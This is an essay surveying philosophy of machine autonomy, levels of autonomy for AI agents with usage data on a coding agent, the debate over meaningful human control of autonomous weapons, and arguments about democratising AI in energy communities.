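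Their spectrum conflicts directly with Noorman's denial that machines and humans belong on a single scale, and steering a car and revising one's values do look too different to share one. Also, not all of the requirements are capacities. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example from Joseph Raz of a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His mind may be perfectly sound, but he isn't autonomous because he has no rope, and he depends on other people to get one. So even on a view that starts from capacities, autonomy depends partly on social circumstances.

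### Buses and low bridges

A constructivist also has to explain why the world so often fails to fit our descriptions of it. In *Artifacts as Social Agents*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2005) makes this point with an example from Langdon Winner, who claimed that the bridges over the roads to Long Island were often only nine feet high and so kept out the buses that many black New Yorkers depended on. Brey says a ten-foot bus won't fit under these bridges, however drivers interpret them.

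The sociologist Steve Woolgar answered objections like this by arguing that what seems self-evident is itself a social achievement and could change. Brey grants that all our perceptions of physical features are partly socially constructed, but doubts that we gain anything by questioning the height of a bus. He proposes a "differentiated constructivism", on which some of an artefact's effects are physical, some come from how people represent it, and many are a mixture of the two that we can usually separate. Pink baby clothes reinforce a stereotype only because of what people take pink to mean. The bridges physically stopped buses, but they kept out black visitors only because of who had to travel by bus.

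Applied to autonomy, the objection is that a machine's behaviour doesn't change because people describe it differently. If a drone's camera can't distinguish a bus from a truck at dusk, renaming the drone "supervised" won't help. This is true. (Typing an instruction into a language model does change what it does, but as an input to the program, like a coin in a vending machine.)

The objection does not affect the claims that the meaning of "autonomous" varies with context and that people negotiate who is responsible for a machine. It challenges the claim that what a machine does unaided depends on human arrangements, but refutes it only if "arrangements" means descriptions. Noorman's examples mostly concern design, procedure and the division of work, which change what happens. An engineer can raise a bridge, and a commander can keep the drone on the ground at dusk. Noorman seems to need Brey's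 position, though it requires her to say in each case how much the physical machine contributes.

### A year in a robotics laboratory

In *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, Xu and Hauser (2024) report on a year of observing designers at work in a university engineering laboratory, which makes arguments about design easier to assess. They made 45 visits of two to five hours each, followed two projects involving 16 roboticists, and interviewed seven of them. One team was building a humanoid robot, called Dra in the paper, and the other a chair-shaped robot for moving hospital patients.

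In one session the first team tested code meant to let Dra, by itself, pick up a hammer-like object and put it in a box. The code did nothing to keep the robot steady, so one roboticist put his feet on its heels while another held it. A ceiling tether protected it from falls, and the team later gave it bigger feet. Dra also had a short reach, so the team marked the floor and table with bright tape to show where the robot and the objects had to go.

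The team also filmed Dra cooking instant noodles. Off camera, they opened the packet and poured the water, which could have damaged the robot. They replaced the foil seasoning sachet with a plastic bottle that its grippers could hold. An operator in a virtual-reality headset, also off camera, controlled its movements. The video wasn't fraudulent, because its title said the robot was teleoperated, but it didn't show autonomy. The hammer test is better evidence because the code was supposed to control the robot.

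These details help address Mulkay's old challenge about what counts as a *working* machine. The roboticists sometimes changed the task when the robot couldn't do it. For example, "cooking noodles" came to exclude opening the packet and adding the water.

Xu and Hauser call robotic autonomy "co-constructed, negotiated, and contested", which resembles Noorman's view. They adopt this position in their theoretical introduction, before they present any observations, so we shouldn't count it as a finding. They also deliberately approached the roboticists as friends, and admit that they did not fully address how power in the laboratory may have shaped the work. The main limitation is that they studied only one academic laboratory, with fragile prototypes. A factory robot may run for months without such hands-on help. We can't tell from one site how much of the help disappears as robots improve,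 or whether a team with another idea of autonomy would have built a different robot.

### Autonomy in AI agents

Researchers on AI agents, programs that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks, have recently taken up similar questions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, the tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

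| User's role | What happens |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. |
| Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the user can request changes. |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or permission for an important step. |
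| Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. To find that level, they would start with no human help and add help until the agent passed a test. This method fits badly with their main idea, that an agent's autonomy is a design decision. An agent may fail without help because its designers told it to ask first or because it is bad at the job, and only the first reflects a design decision.

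*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five levels for regulated work and adds a distinction that seems to fit Brey's view. Designers decide whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself, so requiring a manager to approve a file's deletion doesn't make the file recoverable.

Anthropic researchers studied how much autonomy users allow by analysing millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They concluded that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Neither they nor Feng and colleagues present their work as an application of Noorman's ideas.

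Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, but its longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each new model release that one would expect if capability alone explained it. Users' experience also mattered. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the program act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening.

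The numbers cover only one company's products over a few months, and Claude itself did much of the classifying. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would affect how often they interrupt. Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73 per cent of the agents' actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, but the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower.

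Still, this is fairly good evidence that what a machine does unaided depends partly on who is using it and how the product works. It is weaker evidence that the parties settle this among themselves on roughly equal terms, because Anthropic makes both the model and the product. It also chose the default setting, which requires users to approve each action.

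## From autonomy to control: meaningful human control and democratic control, 2018–2026

A person who approves every action of an AI agent may still control very little. If she clicks "yes" forty times an hour without reading the requests, the agent acts much as it would without her. Campaigners against autonomous weapons met the same problem more than a decade ago and asked for "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, of the NGO Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate such weapons, as Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*.

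The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to "meaningful human control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The latest UN conference ended on 21 November 2026. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, although nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the United States and Russia are among the states that have the technology and are reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

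### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 many people had endorsed the phrase "meaningful human control", but engineers and officials still had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility. On this account, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street and knows he should help, but cannot make himself go out, does not meet the first condition. The account does not require human decisions to be uncaused, so it avoids Tollon's objection to Johnson's view of free will.

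Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat machines as part of the mechanism through which people act. They derive two conditions from this, and a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room because it would show a different number if the room were colder. Tracking therefore depends partly on what a system would do if the circumstances were different. If a drone doesn't fire on a house full of children only because its camera failed, it hasn't shown that it tracks anything. The system must represent the facts correctly and change its behaviour when they give its users a reason to want something else.

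Their best-known example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs and not in the husky ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noorman imagines using the program to warn a farmer that a wolf is near. If the wolf were on a green field, the program could classify it as a husky and raise no alarm. Testing the program on more pictures of the same kind would not reveal this problem.

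The second condition, tracing, requires that we can follow what the system does back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. A drunk driver may be unable to make responsible decisions when he hits someone, but we still blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

When a machine is involved, responsibility often traces back to someone other than the person using it. Pilots of modern airliners defer by default to collision avoidance systems in split-second emergencies. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that a pilot should find out before take-off whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. But he also relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them failed him, the responsibility traces back to that person. Designers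 therefore have a duty to build systems that pilots can check.

A system can meet both conditions without an operator at the controls. The reasons it tracks may be a designer's or a legislator's, and the person who understands it may work far from where it operates. The conditions therefore apply to the whole sociotechnical system. To check whether an airliner meets them, we would have to look at training, maintenance records and the airline's procedures as well as the software.

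### What Noorman says about the standard

In her revised encyclopedia entry, Noorman sets out both conditions, attributes them to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and notes that the conditions affect the design of institutions as well as computers. She then turns to a section on responsibility as a practice. She writes that their analysis draws attention to what responsibility does socially. We expect a robotics company to build in safeguards and penalize it if it doesn't. The company may respond by building safer robots, but it may also look for ways to shift the blame.

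She illustrates the second possibility with work by Helen Nissenbaum. In the 1990s, Nissenbaum complained that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while disclaiming responsibility for how well they worked, and that people too easily accepted bugs as inevitable. Noorman concludes that our ways of holding people responsible are "continuously changing and negotiated", partly in response to new technology. She also discusses Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, which describes how the public and the media tend to blame the nearest operator after an accident, even though that operator may have had hardly any control. Elish's idea suggests why tracing is not enough by itself. Even if a system's designers have made sure that somebody suitable can answer for it, the public may still blame somebody else.

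Noorman herself links the two conditions to responsibility practices, but this isn't an endorsement. An encyclopedia entry is mainly exposition, and she does not say whether the conditions are the right ones. She also doesn't seem to have taken a position on the standard elsewhere in print. In June 2024 she gave a talk in Delft called *Meaningful Human-AI interaction?* (2024), but the title is mostly the name of the seminar series with a question mark added, so we can't infer her position from it.

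### Can people negotiate their way to weak control?

Both approaches concern more than the machine itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state conditions that an arrangement can fail to meet even if everyone involved is content with it. Noorman instead describes how people settle what counts as adequate control and who answers for it.

Suppose an air force, a manufacturer and a ministry agree that ten seconds is long enough to judge a target. They put it in the manual and train operators to follow it, and eventually nobody questions it. If meaningful control is whatever the parties agree on, we have no grounds for saying that they are wrong. But if an operator needs a minute to tell a bus from a truck, their agreement won't make her faster, so Brey's point about low bridges applies to reaction times too.

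A constructivist can reply that someone still has to interpret and apply a fixed standard. The tracking condition is about *relevant* reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition requires these to be human reasons but does not specify whose. They also accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a particular system meets it, and that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals.

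Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds another ambiguity, since the reasons could be either those that motivate people or those they ought to act on. If a commander wants to shell a village out of revenge, a weapon that does so tracks his motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the standard must therefore concern the reasons people ought to act on. He adds that tracking can help decide who is responsible only if these reasons differ from one agent to another, which many consequentialists deny. People therefore have to take sides in moral philosophy before they can apply the condition, and the commander, his lawyers and the villagers may disagree.

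This reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Countries also have to decide what counts as drunk driving, and their blood alcohol limits differ, but a driver at five times the highest limit is drunk in all of them. Interpretation matters most in borderline cases, and the ten-second rule may not be one. Noorman can accept that some negotiated choices are bad, but describing how people negotiate doesn't tell us which, so she also needs a standard for judging them.

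The middle is fairly wide, though, as a recent dispute shows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons will fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them. Wood objects that we control many things that track no moral reasons. He imagines setting his office thermostat and forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat can't adjust for the colleague's condition, but Wood still controls it and is at fault.

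In his view, a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can intervene after launch, as long as the people who launch it understand it and set suitable limits. An anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers might be acceptable at night, far from any farm or building site, but not beside one. He thinks Article 36's demand for control over "individual attacks" is a disguised ban that would also prohibit anti-missile systems hardly anyone objects to. He is more worried about programs that recommend targets, because an analyst who accepts every recommendation has handed her judgement to the program, even though she makes each final decision herself.

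Wood is right that the forgetful host is to blame for the cold room. But he also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. His standard makes it easy to say who is responsible, but it is much weaker than the one Moyes wanted, since careless people could meet it while killing bystanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want control to prevent some of that carelessness. The two sides use "meaningful human control" for different demands, as Noorman and Johnson found engineers doing with "autonomy". Wood also assumes that the people deploying weapons act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, the kind of machine that worried Matthias.

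Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says that interpretations of the phrase have diverged, and tries to reconcile them. Calvert's framework keeps tracking and tracing, and distinguishes people close to a machine, such as the driver of an automated car, from more distant ones, such as its designers and regulators. Both groups can improve control over time, the driver by learning from experience when to take over, and the designers by updating the software after a run of near misses. Calvert also wants a broad range of stakeholders to take part in design and evaluation, and people to be able to challenge how a system performs.

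In this framework, society helps to determine what meaningful human control involves and what is acceptable. That leaves little difference between the fixed standard and the negotiated one. But Calvert's diagram shows society as a single box, and the paper deliberately leaves out its inner workings. The diagram therefore doesn't show an engineer whom to ask when members of society disagree.

### Who decides where the solar power goes

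Noorman and the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra took up that question in "Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective" (2023). Technology companies often use "democratising" to mean making AI cheap and easy to use, and a Google engineer compared it to building an affordable microwave. Noorman and Swierstra think this misses the problem, because people can decline to buy a microwave, but some AI systems make decisions that bind everyone in a neighbourhood.

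Noorman and Swierstra's main example is the renewable energy community, a group of people who produce, use and trade electricity together. When the solar panels produce more than the houses need, software can decide whether to charge someone's car, fill a shared battery or sell the surplus to the grid. The decision may change everyone's bills, including those of residents who have no panels. Noorman and Swierstra call such decisions political, following David Easton's definition of politics as the authoritative allocation of value. The choice of machine-learning model also matters, because some models schedule car charging very efficiently but give drivers little say over when it happens, while others are less efficient but let drivers choose.

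A system like this could satisfy both tracking and tracing and still leave the residents out. Suppose the grid company wants to keep its costs down, the software reliably does that, and a chief engineer understands the software and will answer for it. Humans then control the system, but the residents who pay the bills are not among them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the residents' reasons are relevant too, but their definition doesn't establish that, so others would have to. Although Noorman and Swierstra don't discuss tracking and tracing, the comparison shows how their paper changes the question from whether humans have control to which humans have it.

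Noorman and Swierstra use the political theorist Mark Warren's work to say what a democratic answer would be. Warren asks whether a political system performs three functions, rather than defending one model, such as direct or representative democracy. Noorman and Swierstra ask how AI might help or hinder each function in an energy community.

| Function | How AI could help | How AI could hinder |
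|---|---|---|
| Giving the people a decision affects real power to influence it | More households can feed power into the grid without overloading it. | Households that can't afford the right equipment supply no data, so the software leaves them out. |
| Turning individual wishes into a shared agenda | Neighbours can find one another and share energy. | Automated trading gives them no occasion to discuss whether to cut costs or emissions. |
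| Making collective decisions and carrying them out | The software applies the agreed rule reliably. | Residents can't easily challenge a rule they can't see in a company's software. |

Warren lists seven practices that can serve these functions: recognising one another as members, resisting, deliberating, voting, representing, joining and exiting. Each has weaknesses, so a democracy has to combine them. Voting, for example, is quick and clear but counts only the preferences people already have. Deliberation can change those preferences but takes a long time and may end without agreement. Noorman and Swierstra use the list to criticise earlier proposals, including "Democratic AI" by Koster and colleagues, in which an algorithm offers ways of sharing resources and a majority picks one. The proposal includes voting but no deliberation, and Koster and colleagues don't explain who gets a vote.

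Noorman and Swierstra add technology to Warren's account, which says little about it. They imagine a community that agrees to charge cars on a first-come, first-served basis. Later, most members come to think that doctors and others with critical jobs should go first. If the designers built in the original rule without any way to change it, the members' new agreement has no effect on the charging. Consulting people at the design stage is therefore not enough. The paper doesn't follow a real community through such a decision, but it describes what Mulkay asked constructivists for, a case in which different agreements require different machines.

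It also supplies part of the standard that was missing from the ten-second rule. By that standard, the rule was badly made because the people who live under the drones had no say in it. This doesn't show that ten seconds is too short, since a fully democratic assembly could approve the same number. To show that, we would need something like the tracking condition, along with actual timings.

### Himmelreich's objections

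In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had already argued against wider public participation in decisions about AI. He holds that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic.

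Noorman and Swierstra concentrate on the first objection. As they report it, Himmelreich thinks that citizens can demand democratic justification from something that coerces them, pervades their lives or organises their cooperation. In his view, states do all three while AI by itself does none, so democratic institutions should set the general rules and experts should make the detailed decisions, such as which data to train a model on.

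They agree that an algorithm on its own, such as a charging algorithm with no cars and no grid, coerces nobody. But a charging algorithm helps shape an energy system that does bind people. They also doubt that anyone can separate the general rules from the details. A parliament may require that electricity be distributed fairly. A private company's engineers then have to turn "fairly" into something a computer can calculate, and may end up with a problem about optimising prices. The engineers make much of the political decision during that translation, after the parliament has finished its work.

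This is a good reply to the first objection, and it weakens the second, because existing institutions may never examine the translation. But the reply doesn't show that residents have to examine it themselves. A competent regulator could do so, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. The reply also doesn't tell us which details deserve public attention. One sensible test would be whether a detail changes who gets what, as the order in which cars charge does but the programming language usually doesn't.

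The third objection is that participation takes time, so if every decision requires a meeting, people with free evenings will make the decisions. The best reply is representation, which is on Warren's list. Noorman and Swierstra point out that representation helps because direct participation favours people who have time, live nearby and speak up. Democratising AI need not mean that everyone takes part in everything, and better administration could be one way to democratise it. Himmelreich then disagrees mainly with people who want direct participation, some of whom Noorman and Swierstra also criticise.

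His last two objections are harder to answer. One is that a neighbourhood could vote, by a good procedure, to keep its cheap electricity from a poorer district next door. Noorman and Swierstra say that a full analysis would cover the larger energy system, but they don't attempt one. The other is that the software could leave out a household that can't afford a smart meter. That household needs a meter more than a vote, although it might get the meter by voting.
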